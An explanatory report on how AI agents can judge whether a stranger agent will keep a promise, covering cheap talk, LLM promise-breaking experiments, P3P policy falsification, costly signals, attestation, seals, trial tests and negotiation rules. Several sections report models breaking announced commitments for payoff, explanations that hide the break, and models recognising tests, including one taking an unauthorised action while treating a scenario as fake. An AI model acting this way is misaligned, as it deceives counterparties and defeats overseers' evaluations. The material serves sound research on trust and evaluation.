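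In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two selfish GPT-4o agents never cooperated without messages, and cooperated 14% of the time when they exchanged messages in English. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 2% of the time with English messages and 53% with numbers. DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 33% of the time with English messages and 74% on average in all the other conditions. An agent can't assume that talking to a stranger will make cooperation more likely.

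Communication can work even when it reduces cooperation. When a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent played Stag Hunt, they cooperated 52% of the time without messages and 35% with messages in English. The selfish agent's message may have warned its partner, which then sensibly played safe. In one prisoner's dilemma, a selfish GPT-4o agent argued that both should choose the uncooperative option, and then chose it. It could have gained by falsely promising to cooperate. A few published examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model told to be selfish won't necessarily lie about it.

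The number messages had no agreed meaning. In 18 of 50 Snowdrift games, the cooperative GPT-4o agent sent ten 3s, the payoff from joint cooperation, and cooperated, while the selfish one sent ten 5s, the payoff from exploiting a partner, and did not. A similar pattern appeared in Stag Hunt, where the cooperative agent sent ten 4s, again the payoff from joint cooperation. It then cooperated in nine of those 18 games, so the message predicted its choice no better than chance.

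Receivers still reacted to numbers like these. In one-shot games, the receiver's action depended on the numbers in 21 of 60 tests when the other agent had meant them as a message. The result was similar, 23 of 57, when the other agent had only been asked for random numbers. When the numbers came from a random-number generator, the action depended on them in 0 of 53 tests. So text from agent B might change agent A's decision even if it contains no promise or other clear meaning.

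### Promises that pay to break

An incompatible B has more incentive to break its word than most of these agents, because it deals with A only once and earns twice as much by doing so. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, in which nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played six one-shot games. Each prompt gave the rules, what the model had "publicly announced" it would do and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its action in private. Shi and colleagues ran every scenario five times and counted the most common answer.

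The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Many of these departures were harmless or even helpful. In one game, three agents fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose a model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. By catching one fish instead, the model saves the lake. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures by their effect and measured how often models took each kind of chance when it arose:

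| Effect of breaking the announcement | Share of chances taken |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The model doesn't gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

Selling the client records belongs in the second row. The 38.4% is an average, and the rate was much higher in Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma, the two games where every profitable departure hurts the group. In Public Goods, players contribute tokens to a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, each token returns only half a token to the player who gave it. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a bill equally, and each gains by announcing a cheap dish and then ordering an expensive one.

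The published rates for each game imply that the models took about 66% of such chances in Public Goods and 77% in the Diner's Dilemma. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B took nearly all of them in both games. Qwen3-30B took none in Public Goods, but that may not be a sign of honesty, because in another game it usually stuck to its announcement even when deviating would have helped it and harmed nobody.

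A rough calculation shows what this could mean for A. Suppose every B promises confidentiality, and a share *k* of incompatible Bs keep the promise even though breaking it would pay. Half of all Bs are compatible, so

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*k*.

*p* is above 0.6 when *k* is more than 0.2. The models kept 23% of tempting announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and 34% in Public Goods, so *p* would be 0.62 or 0.67, and A should give access, though only by a small margin. But if A knew that B ran on a model like GPT-5, which kept almost none, *p* would be 0.5 and A should decline. A could therefore learn more from knowing which model B uses than from B's promise.

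These numbers are too limited for A to rely on. Each model faced only 12 tempting announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, and the gains differed from B's. The prompts also told the models to maximise their own payout and didn't mention honesty. That setup reasonably approximates an agent whose principal cares only about profit, but the results are weaker evidence about one whose principal has told it to keep its word.

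### Announcements the models did not make

The biggest limitation of the experiment is that Shi and colleagues assigned the models' announcements instead of letting the models choose them. They did this so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably also break one it chose itself.

That is plausible but far from certain. A model that planned to contribute nothing might have announced nothing, and so had no promise to break. It might also be less bound, in whatever sense a model can be, by a promise it didn't write. Farrell suggested that making a promise can influence the decision that follows, and assigning the promise removes much of that influence. On the other hand, a model that could choose its words might promise a large contribution to encourage others and then keep its own tokens. Promises that models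 write themselves could therefore be more reliable than assigned ones, or less. The 56.6% is best read as how often models abandoned a stated plan when their instructions rewarded payout, not as the share of their own promises they would break.

Shi and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated all 20,428 broken announcements for how far the explanation acknowledged the break:

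| Score | What the explanation does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't mention the announcement | 50% |
| 2 | Mentions it but not the departure from it | 4% |
| 3 | Acknowledges a change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering" | 30% |
| 4 | Uses words like "lie" or "break promise" | 5% |
| 5 | Reasons about strategy, such as the action being private | 12% |

Scores differed a great deal between models. About 83% of GPT-5-mini's explanations scored 1, while 40% of Qwen3-235B's scored 4 or 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch no fish, then took five and explained that nothing in the rules enforced announcements.

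Shi and colleagues conclude that most promise-breaking looks like unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception. The scores support this only weakly, because the announcement was in the prompt and a model asked for "brief reasoning" might take it into account without mentioning it. Some explanations also don't match the action. In one, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but the recorded action was to catch five.

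If A searched B's decision log for signs of bad faith, it would probably miss most broken promises, because the promise was absent from half of the explanations in this experiment.

### Why human promises may be a poor guide

In a 2010 meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, the psychologist Daniel Balliet found that communication raised cooperation among people by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46), and agents that exchange text are in the weaker of these two conditions. The experiments by Clark and colleagues also showed that people do not always keep their agreements.

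People also keep promises for reasons outside the payoffs, such as guilt or a wish to be seen as decent. Lorè and colleagues cite several experiments in which people told the truth more often than theory predicts. A language model can pick up similar conduct from human writing and from training, and that conduct may be quite robust in some models. But B's principal can change B's instructions before any meeting, which is easier than changing a person's conscience, and can run the new version in thousands of deals at once. A record of honest dealings with B is therefore good evidence only while B's model and instructions stay the same.

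### Privacy declarations on 33,139 websites

Websites have already tried machine-readable declarations on a large scale. In 2002, the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). It let a website describe its privacy practices in a form that a browser could compare with the user's preferences. A site could also send a compact policy, which used three- and four-letter codes to describe how the site used cookies (small files that sites store in a browser).

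Microsoft's Internet Explorer used compact policies to decide which cookies to accept. By default, it blocked a third-party cookie (one from a site other than the one the user was visiting) if the site that set it sent no policy or declared that it collected identifying data without offering a choice. A site with poor privacy practices therefore had its third-party cookies blocked whether it declared those practices honestly or sent no policy. Like an incompatible B, it gained by sending whatever policy would get its cookies accepted.

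In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and used a program to check them for invalid, missing or contradictory codes. They found errors on 11,176 sites, or 34%. These included 21 of the 48 most-visited sites that had a compact policy, and 134 sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe.

They identified three likely causes:

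- **Typing mistakes.** Some sites wrote "TIA" instead of "TAI", the code for tailoring a page to its visitor.
- **Misunderstanding.** Others used "CUS", which probably came from an early draft of the standard.
- **Avoiding the filter.** Thousands of sites had the same invalid policy, which other people had recommended as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies.

98% of the invalid policies got the site's cookies past the browser's default settings. One reason is that P3P treats a missing code as a denial, so a site that left out the codes for the kinds of data it collected was in effect declaring that it collected none of them. The same weakness lets an agent improve its score by deleting an unfavorable value from its card.

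The true share of misleading policies was probably higher than 34%, because the program could only detect policies that broke the format or contradicted themselves, not false policies with valid codes. Leon and colleagues cite an earlier study of 21 popular sites in which every site's full P3P policy conflicted with its written privacy policy. However, the 34% overstates the number of separate mistakes, since some companies used the same faulty policy on many sites. The share with errors was 24% when counted by domain name.

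A stricter browser could have rejected every invalid policy, but sites that wanted to avoid the filter could then have copied a valid one just as easily. Agents that compare cards should still reject invalid ones, since this catches honest mistakes and lazy copying. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, so a false one could in principle have led to a penalty. By the time of the study in 2010, the US Federal Trade Commission had not taken action against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

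## Checking a declaration against evidence

An incompatible agent B can send any words that a compatible one can, so agent A needs evidence that incompatible Bs find harder to produce. A starts with even odds that B will keep the records confidential and should give access once the odds exceed 1.5 to 1, which corresponds to the 0.6 threshold. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by the rate at which compatible Bs produce it divided by the rate at which incompatible Bs do. A should therefore act on evidence that is more than 1.5 times as common among compatible Bs as among incompatible ones. A promise that every B makes has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

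### Signals that cost a seller more

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in 1973, using education as his example. In a simple version, employers would pay an able worker 10 and a less able one 0, but can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the able worker 1 and the less able one 2. If employers pay 10 to anyone with six units, an able worker nets 4, while a less able one would net −2 and so doesn't get the education. Employers can then infer ability from education, even if it teaches nothing useful.

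In the records example, a uniform entry fee can't do this because an incompatible B gains 8 from access and a compatible one gains only 4. Both types would pay a fee below 4, only the incompatible type would pay one between 4 and 8, and neither would pay more than 8. The same problem applies to any burden that falls equally on both types, such as requiring B to solve a computational puzzle.

To separate the types, a signal has to cost an incompatible B more than 8 and a compatible B less than 4. Suppose A asks B to do unpaid sample jobs while an auditor watches everything that leaves B's systems. Each job costs a compatible B 0.5 and an incompatible B 1.2, because an incompatible B has to suspend its sales of other clients' data. Seven jobs cost a compatible B 3.5 and an incompatible B 8.4, so only a compatible B would do them. With six jobs, an incompatible B would still profit, and with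 eight, a compatible B would have nothing left to gain. If a buyer offered 10 for A's records instead of 8, no number of jobs would separate the types.

The signal doesn't have to deter every incompatible B. If all compatible Bs still send it, deterring just over a third of the incompatible ones brings the odds above 1.5. But a compatible B that does seven jobs to inform A keeps only 0.5 of its gain of 4. The signal also reveals what B stands to lose and gain rather than what it values. B would lose little from the audit if it respects its clients, but also if it simply has no buyers.

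### When silence gives B away

B wouldn't need a costly signal if it could prove what it was. Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that B may then offer that proof even if nobody requires it to.

Suppose every B has an independent audit of its data handling, graded from 1 (worst) to 5, with each grade equally common. B can show the audit or withhold it, but can't alter it. If nobody showed one, A would assume the average grade of 3, so Bs with a 4 or 5 would do better to show theirs. The remaining Bs would then average 2, which gives those with a 3 a reason to show theirs too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so Bs with a 2 do the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with only the Bs graded 1 withholding their audits, so A can infer their grade.

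Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome under three conditions. The sender can prove anything that is true, it always prefers a more favourable response, and the receiver has diminishing marginal utility. Wu also lists models in which senders reveal good news and hide bad news. Between strangers, unravelling can fail for several reasons:

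- B may have no proof to show. "We will not sell the records" is about a future act, and an audit covers past ones.
- A may not know whether B has proof. Say 80% of Bs are compatible, but only half of those have had an audit. Among the silent Bs, there are then two compatible ones for every incompatible one, so *p* is 0.67. A gives them access, and the sellers get in with the honest Bs that have no audit.
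- Showing the proof may be costly. If the audit report would expose B's other clients or its methods, and this costs B more than 4, even a compatible B stays silent.
- A may not draw the inference. A scoring rule that ignores missing values, like the one used earlier to compare cards, lets B hide bad news for free.

Partial proof can still make other statements more believable. In one of Wu's examples, a firm can hire an applicant for finance or accounting, or reject them. Half of all applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one. A degree proves that an applicant is skilled, but not at which job. If the firm sees only the degree, it expects to lose 0.5 by hiring for either job, so it rejects everyone.

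Now suppose applicants can also say which job they want. They all value a finance job at 2 and an accounting job at 1. In the best equilibrium, analysts with a degree always ask for finance, while accountants ask for each job half the time. The firm hires everyone with a degree who asks for accounting, because they must be accountants. Two thirds of those who ask for finance are analysts, so the firm breaks even on hiring them and hires half. Either request is then worth 1 on average to an applicant with a degree, so nobody gains by switching. Unskilled applicants can make the same requests, but the firm doesn't hire them without a degree.

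Wu shows that in every equilibrium of this kind of game, evidence sorts the senders into groups, and whatever else they say within a group is cheap talk. A can use a security certificate to rule out careless Bs, but if Bs that sell and Bs that don't can both earn one, "we never sell" is still cheap talk among the Bs that hold it.

### Credentials and identity

A credential is a third party's signed statement about its holder, for example that a firm has a licence to process personal data. Some credentials are sensitive, so two strangers may not want to show each other everything at once. Around 2000, William Winsborough, Kent Seamons and colleagues developed automated trust negotiation, in which each side gives each of its credentials a policy that lists what the other side must show first.

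In the records example, A might require a data-processing licence. B shows its licence only to members of its trade association, and A shows its membership to anyone. So A shows its membership, B shows its licence, and A gives access. If A showed its membership only to licence holders, neither could go first and the negotiation would fail. The procedure protects both sides' private information, but it can't make the licence more informative. If sellers hold licences as often as other firms do, seeing B's licence doesn't change A's estimate of how likely B is to be a seller.

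Credentials designed for AI agents mostly concern identity and authority. The *Agent Identity Protocol*, an Internet-Draft by Singla (2026), gives each agent a permanent identifier and a token to present to others. A can use the token to check which agent it is dealing with, which person or organisation authorised it, what it has permission to do, and whether anyone has revoked that permission. Permissions can be narrow, such as reading email but not sending it. As in Somoza's protocol, an agent can't pass on permissions it lacks. For sensitive operations, A has to check for revocation on every interaction.

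These checks would stop an impostor or an agent that exceeds its principal's instructions. They don't help when the principal wants the sale, because the principal grants the permissions. Singla also leaves prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) outside the protocol's scope, so an agent with a valid token could be following an attacker's instructions. The checks mainly give A the name of someone to hold responsible.

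### What a hash or a hardware report proves

Attestation concerns the software itself. Somoza's provenance document can include a hash of B's system prompt, and the identity record in Singla's draft has a field for a hash of the model. This field is optional even for sensitive operations, but the registry attaches a warning to an agent that leaves it empty.

A hash shows which file B has named, but not that B is running it. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of that. A suitable processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A can then confirm that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software, as long as the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has extracted the key. If B rents its model from another company, that company has to supply the evidence.

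Models differed in Shi and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that knowing which model B runs on can be quite useful. A could run similar tests on its own copy of B's model, but without attestation it couldn't be sure that the results applied to B.

The same model can still behave differently in different products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block some tasks, and when they trigger, a different Claude model may take over the conversation. A hash of the weights would be the same for both products and wouldn't show which model was answering at a given moment.

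B's behavior also depends on its instructions. Anthropic tested whether its models would contradict their stated beliefs under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models because it was more willing to follow a system prompt that asked for a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, when it reasoned that the claim would do little harm. A would therefore need to read B's prompt, not just see its hash. Even then, B's principal could mislead B later.

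If B's principal can reach the records, an employee can sell a copy even while the attested agent behaves perfectly. A could insist that the records stay inside an attested program that cannot send them out. This may well be the best protection available, but it removes B's opportunity to sell the records, so A learns nothing about B's values.

### Seals from a third party

A could also leave the checking to a certifier. Websites have tried certification, and Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009) measured the results for about half a million popular sites. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, which ran automated checks for bad conduct. For example, it entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

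| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% | × 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% | × 2.4 |

The last column shows the share of trustworthy sites that held the seal divided by the share of untrustworthy sites that did. It is calculated from Edelman's counts. If seals for agents followed the TRUSTe pattern, seeing one should lower A's estimate from 0.5 to 0.31. The BBBOnLine pattern would raise it to 0.71, which is enough to give access. But only three untrustworthy sites had the BBBOnLine seal, and the difference from other sites wasn't statistically significant.

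Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, and each site paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onward and concluded that none required a site to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. The New York attorney general's lawsuit later revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to.

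TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected, reasonably, that SiteAdvisor marked sites down for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending a lot of email. Edelman answers that users treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. An agent can be more careful and read the seal's criteria, which may not mention resale.

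BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, a business association. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants. A certifier for AI agents would face the same trade-off between checking thoroughly and certifying many applicants, but on a larger scale, because there could be millions of agents and each might change every week.

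A new seal's early results may also overstate its reliability, because honest early members can build a reputation for the seal that attracts dishonest members later. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006.

### Tests before admission

A can also give B a trial job with invented records and an apparent chance to sell them. Suppose compatible Bs pass 95% of the time and fail otherwise through some accident. What a pass is worth then depends on how often incompatible Bs pass:

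| Incompatible Bs that pass | A's estimate after a pass | Value to A of giving access |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| 63% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.51 | −0.9 |

With a 20% pass rate, A gains an average of 1.3 for each B it tests, before subtracting the cost of the test. Perfect knowledge would be worth 2. With a 90% pass rate, A should decline even when B passes.

A could try to compensate for the weak test by repeating it. If incompatible Bs passed 90% of the time and each result were independent, eight passes in a row would raise A's estimate to 0.61. But a third of compatible Bs would fail at least once, and A's average gain would be close to zero. The results probably wouldn't be independent, because a B that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next.

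A test becomes much less useful even if only some incompatible Bs recognise it. Suppose a share *r* of them recognise the test and behave well until it is over, and the rest pass 20% of the time. Their overall pass rate is *r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), which reaches the break-even 63% when *r* is 0.54.

### Models that recognise tests

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether a user or a grader would receive the output. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.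 *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that larger models also tended to do better, across 15 open models.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure what models can recognise when prompted, not what they notice or act on unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour. In one study, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. In another, adding such reasoning to open models had little effect on their answers.

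A third study in the review, more worrying for A, found that models fine-tuned on documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer on safety tests without mentioning that they were being tested. If A's test is public, B's developer could train B on descriptions of it, perhaps unintentionally.

A can't correct for this by measuring how well B recognises tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found that recognising a test, behaving differently in it and being controllable vary independently. Models that recognise a test also don't always behave better. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some transcripts, the activity indicated that the model was treating the situation as a fake test, yet it took an unauthorised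 action. In others, it behaved well and never mentioned a test. Anthropic had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

B's decision log would be little help in telling whether B knew it was being tested. Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which outputs would contain such a sign. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained not to mention being tested in its reasoning. It could still recognize a test from cues in the prompt nearly as well as the model it was built from.

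Professional testers have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often referred to being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It cites an experiment in which researchers made a model behave in tests as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity, which A can't do to a stranger's agent.

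A's best option is probably to hide the test inside real work. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. SiteAdvisor's method would suit the records example. One address it gave to Maxmoolah.com, a site with TRUSTe's seal, received 485 different emails a week. A could add a few invented clients, each with an email address that A uses nowhere else, to a first batch of real records. Any marketing sent to those addresses would be strong evidence that the records had been sold.

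This could miss a buyer who never writes to the clients, or a patient seller. If the first batch is a tenth of the records, selling it earns B 0.8 instead of the 0.4 it gets for keeping them confidential. B would give up that extra 0.4 for a good chance at the full 8 later, whether or not it suspected a test.

### Track records and fresh names

A longer history gives B more chances to be caught. Suppose an incompatible B sells the records in every deal, and one sale in ten comes to light. After *n* deals without a known breach, A's estimate is

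*p* = 1 / (1 + 0.9^*n*).

Four clean deals are enough to bring *p* just above 0.6, and twenty bring it to 0.89. If only one sale in a hundred comes to light, A needs 41. The history also has to involve similar stakes, since a B that kept cheap records safe may not do the same with valuable ones. (The fear of losing a good record may also deter B from selling, but that is an incentive rather than evidence about its type.)

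Somebody also has to collect an agent's history honestly. In Singla's protocol, agents can endorse one another with a score from 1 to 5. Before accepting an endorsement, a registry must check that the signature is valid, that both agents are registered, that nobody has revoked the endorser and that the score is in range. None of these checks requires evidence that the two agents ever worked together. B's principal could register fifty agents and have them all endorse B. Singla leaves the formula for the overall reputation score to each registry, so a careful registry could give such endorsements less weight.

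An incompatible B that gets caught can return under a new identifier. If 100 compatible and 100 incompatible Bs enter a market each year, and each incompatible one is caught twice and returns both times under a new identifier, A meets 100 compatible newcomers and 300 incompatible ones. A should then estimate a 0.25 probability, rather than 0.5, that an agent with no history is compatible, which makes it even harder for compatible newcomers to get a first deal.

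Singla ties reputation to a single identifier and forbids registries from transferring it from a revoked identifier to a new one. This stops a cheat from keeping a good reputation under a new identifier, but it doesn't stop the cheat from escaping a bad one, which is mostly what a cheat wants. Each agent must also have a named principal, but for low-risk operations the principal can identify itself with a key that it generates for free. Sensitive operations require an identity based on a web domain, which costs very little.

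Copying makes reputations less reliable for software than for people. B's principal could build a good reputation with one honest agent, then run a thousand copies under the same identifier and have each sell a different partner's records before the first complaint arrives. The principal would lose one reputation but profit from a thousand sales. A would do better to accept B's reputation only with attestation that B still has the model and instructions that earned it, and to check the history of the company behind B. A company is harder to replace than an identifier, although a determined seller can register a new company.

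## Negotiating terms when values differ

Even if agent B passes every check, it and agent A may want different terms. Suppose B will never sell the client records but wants to keep them for 90 days to recheck its results. A wants B to delete them as soon as the job is done, because any stored copy could leak. If they can't agree on how long B may keep the records, they have to give up the joint work.

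### The parts of a negotiation

*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes negotiation as a search through a space of possible agreements. Each issue, such as price or delivery date, is one dimension of the space, and each agent would accept only some points in it. The agents propose points until they find one that both accept, or until the rules end the search.

Jennings and colleagues divide negotiation into the issues, the protocol and each agent's method for making decisions. Working out what an agent should do also requires knowing its utilities and its fallback, which is what it gets without a deal.

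| Part | In the records example |
|---|---|
| Issue | How long B may keep the records |
| Utilities | What each period is worth to A and to B |
| Fallback | No joint work, worth 0 to both |
| Protocol | Both declare their utilities, and a program picks the period |
| Strategy | Whether to declare the true utilities |

In many protocols, agents exchange offers instead of declaring their utilities. If an agent can only accept or reject an offer, the proposer has to guess what was wrong with it. A critique, such as "the fee is fine but 90 days is too long", narrows the search. A counter-offer is less explicit about the problem but gives a specific deal that the other side would accept. Agents can also add an issue to the negotiation, as a car dealer does by including a year's insurance, or argue for an offer with threats, rewards and appeals.

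### Thirty days or ninety

A and B have three options. Under a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, they would multiply their gains over their fallbacks for each option, then choose the option with the highest product. The last two columns show what happens if B lies.

| B keeps the records for | Worth to A | Worth to B | Product | B's false declaration | Product after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
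| No time (delete at once) | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 4 | 4 | **16** | 1 | 4 |
| 90 days | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

If both sides are honest, the rule picks 30 days. Nash proved that, when the sides can also agree on lotteries, his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It never picks an option if another would be better for both sides, and it treats sides in identical positions alike. Its choice also stays the same if the sides drop an option it wouldn't have picked, or if one side changes the units of its utilities. For instance, if B doubled all its utilities, every product would double and the rule would still pick 30 days.

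Somoza's protocol takes the stricter of two limits, so it would have picked deletion at once. That option is worth only 1 to B, and the rule would encourage both sides to declare stricter limits than they need.

But B can get a better result under Nash's rule by changing the proportions between its declared numbers. If it declares 0, 1 and 6, the rule picks 90 days. B gets 6 instead of 4, and A gets 1 instead of 4. B could get the same result by declaring its true utilities and inventing a rival offer worth 3.5. Its gain would appear to be 0.5 from 30 days and 2.5 from 90 days, so the products would be 2 for 30 days and 2.5 for 90 days.

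If A also lies, declaring 6, 1 and 0 while B declares 0, 1 and 6, the rule again selects 30 days. If each instead claims that only its favourite option is better than nothing, every product is 0 and there is no deal. So two agents that exaggerate may end up with the deal they would have reached honestly, or with no deal.

### Rules that make lying pointless

In *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) treat designing negotiation rules as a way to influence how companies build their agents. A lecture version of the work, *Consenting Agents*, opens with a telephone that takes bids from three carriers for each long-distance call. The carriers' minimum prices are 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid its own bid, the 18-cent carrier has a reason to bid 19 or more and to spend money on predicting its rivals' bids. If the winner is instead paid the second-lowest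 bid, its own bid affects whether it wins but not how much it earns. Every carrier then does best by bidding its true minimum, and the customer pays 20 cents a minute.

Their main example has two postmen who can redistribute their letters before setting out. In one case, each postman would walk 8 miles to deliver his own letters, but one of them could deliver all the letters in a single 8-mile trip. Honest postmen therefore flip a coin to decide who goes, and each walks 4 miles on average.

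Now the first postman hides a letter for a nearby house and claims that his remaining round is only 6 miles. He can't be expected to accept an 8-mile trip, so the only sensible division gives all the declared letters to the second postman. The first then delivers the hidden letter himself and walks 2 miles.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin remove this advantage by changing what counts as a deal. One postman takes all the declared letters, and a weighted coin decides which. The weights maximise the product of the two postmen's savings. If the first hides his letter, he has a 3/8 chance of walking the full 8 miles, and otherwise he still walks 2 miles to deliver it. His average is

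3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles,

which is slightly worse than the 4 miles he would walk if he were honest.

Whether such rules prevent lies in general depends on how the cost of tasks adds up. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, the best-behaved cases are "concave": an extra set of tasks adds at least as much work to a short list as to a longer list that contains it. Database queries are concave, because two agents that need the same subquery can run it once. Postal rounds often aren't. With the weighted coin, the results are:

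| Lie | Postal rounds | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real task | Never pays | Never pays |
| Inventing a task that the agent can't produce | Can pay, unless the penalty for discovery is high enough | Never pays |
| Inventing a task that the agent can produce on demand | Can pay | Never pays |

The last kind of lie is hard to catch. A postman who has to hand over an imaginary letter can quickly write one.

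Rosenschein and Zlotkin found that lying is harder to prevent when agents give every outcome a graded worth, as A and B do, than when they negotiate over tasks. In the records example, letting Nash's rule also choose lotteries helps a little. B's declaration of 0, 1 and 6 then leads to a 60% chance of 90 days and a 40% chance of deletion at once. That is worth exactly 4 to B, so it gains nothing by lying. But B still gains from a less extreme lie. If it declares 0, 2.5 and 6, the rule picks a 69% chance of 30 days and a 31% chance of 90 days, which is worth 4.6 to B.

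### A limit on every protocol

Bidders in the phone auction have a reason to be honest because the customer pays the winner 2 cents more than it needed. Two agents that bargain with each other have no customer to provide that extra money. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this limits every protocol the agents could use.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one item, under these assumptions:

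- Each side knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other, and the two values are independent.
- The possible values form continuous ranges that overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money, and either may walk away.

Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which the item is sold exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money.

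To apply this to A and B, suppose they start from 30 days and B can pay A a fee to extend that to 90. The extension is worth *v* to B and would harm A by *c*, and each number could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal chance. Each side submits a sealed price. If B's bid is at least A's asking price, B pays the midpoint. In the best-known equilibrium, which Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found, both shade their prices in the range where trade is possible:

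B's bid = ⅔*v* + 1/12

A's asking price = ⅔*c* + ¼

If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, B bids 0.48 and A asks for 0.52, so they don't make a deal, although a fee of 0.5 would have left each of them 0.1 better off. They trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 0.25, and they achieve about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised protocol does better in this case.

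A platform could make both sides honest by charging B 0.4 and paying A 0.6, since neither side's price would then depend on its own declaration. But the platform would lose 0.2, which is the entire gain from the trade.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the choice among three periods, where no money changes hands. It also matters less if the sides know in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If *v* were always above 0.5 and *c* always below it, a fixed fee of 0.5 would work every time. More important for AI agents, the theorem assumes that both sides lie whenever they benefit from it. Two agents that reliably tell the truth could compare *v* with *c* and, if *v* is higher, set the fee halfway between them.

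### What disclosure gives away

An honest declaration can hurt the agent that makes it, even if the other agent never lies. Suppose A reveals its true utilities and B can make a final offer. B offers 90 days or no deal. A accepts because 90 days gives it a utility of 1 and no deal gives it 0, but 30 days would have given it 4.

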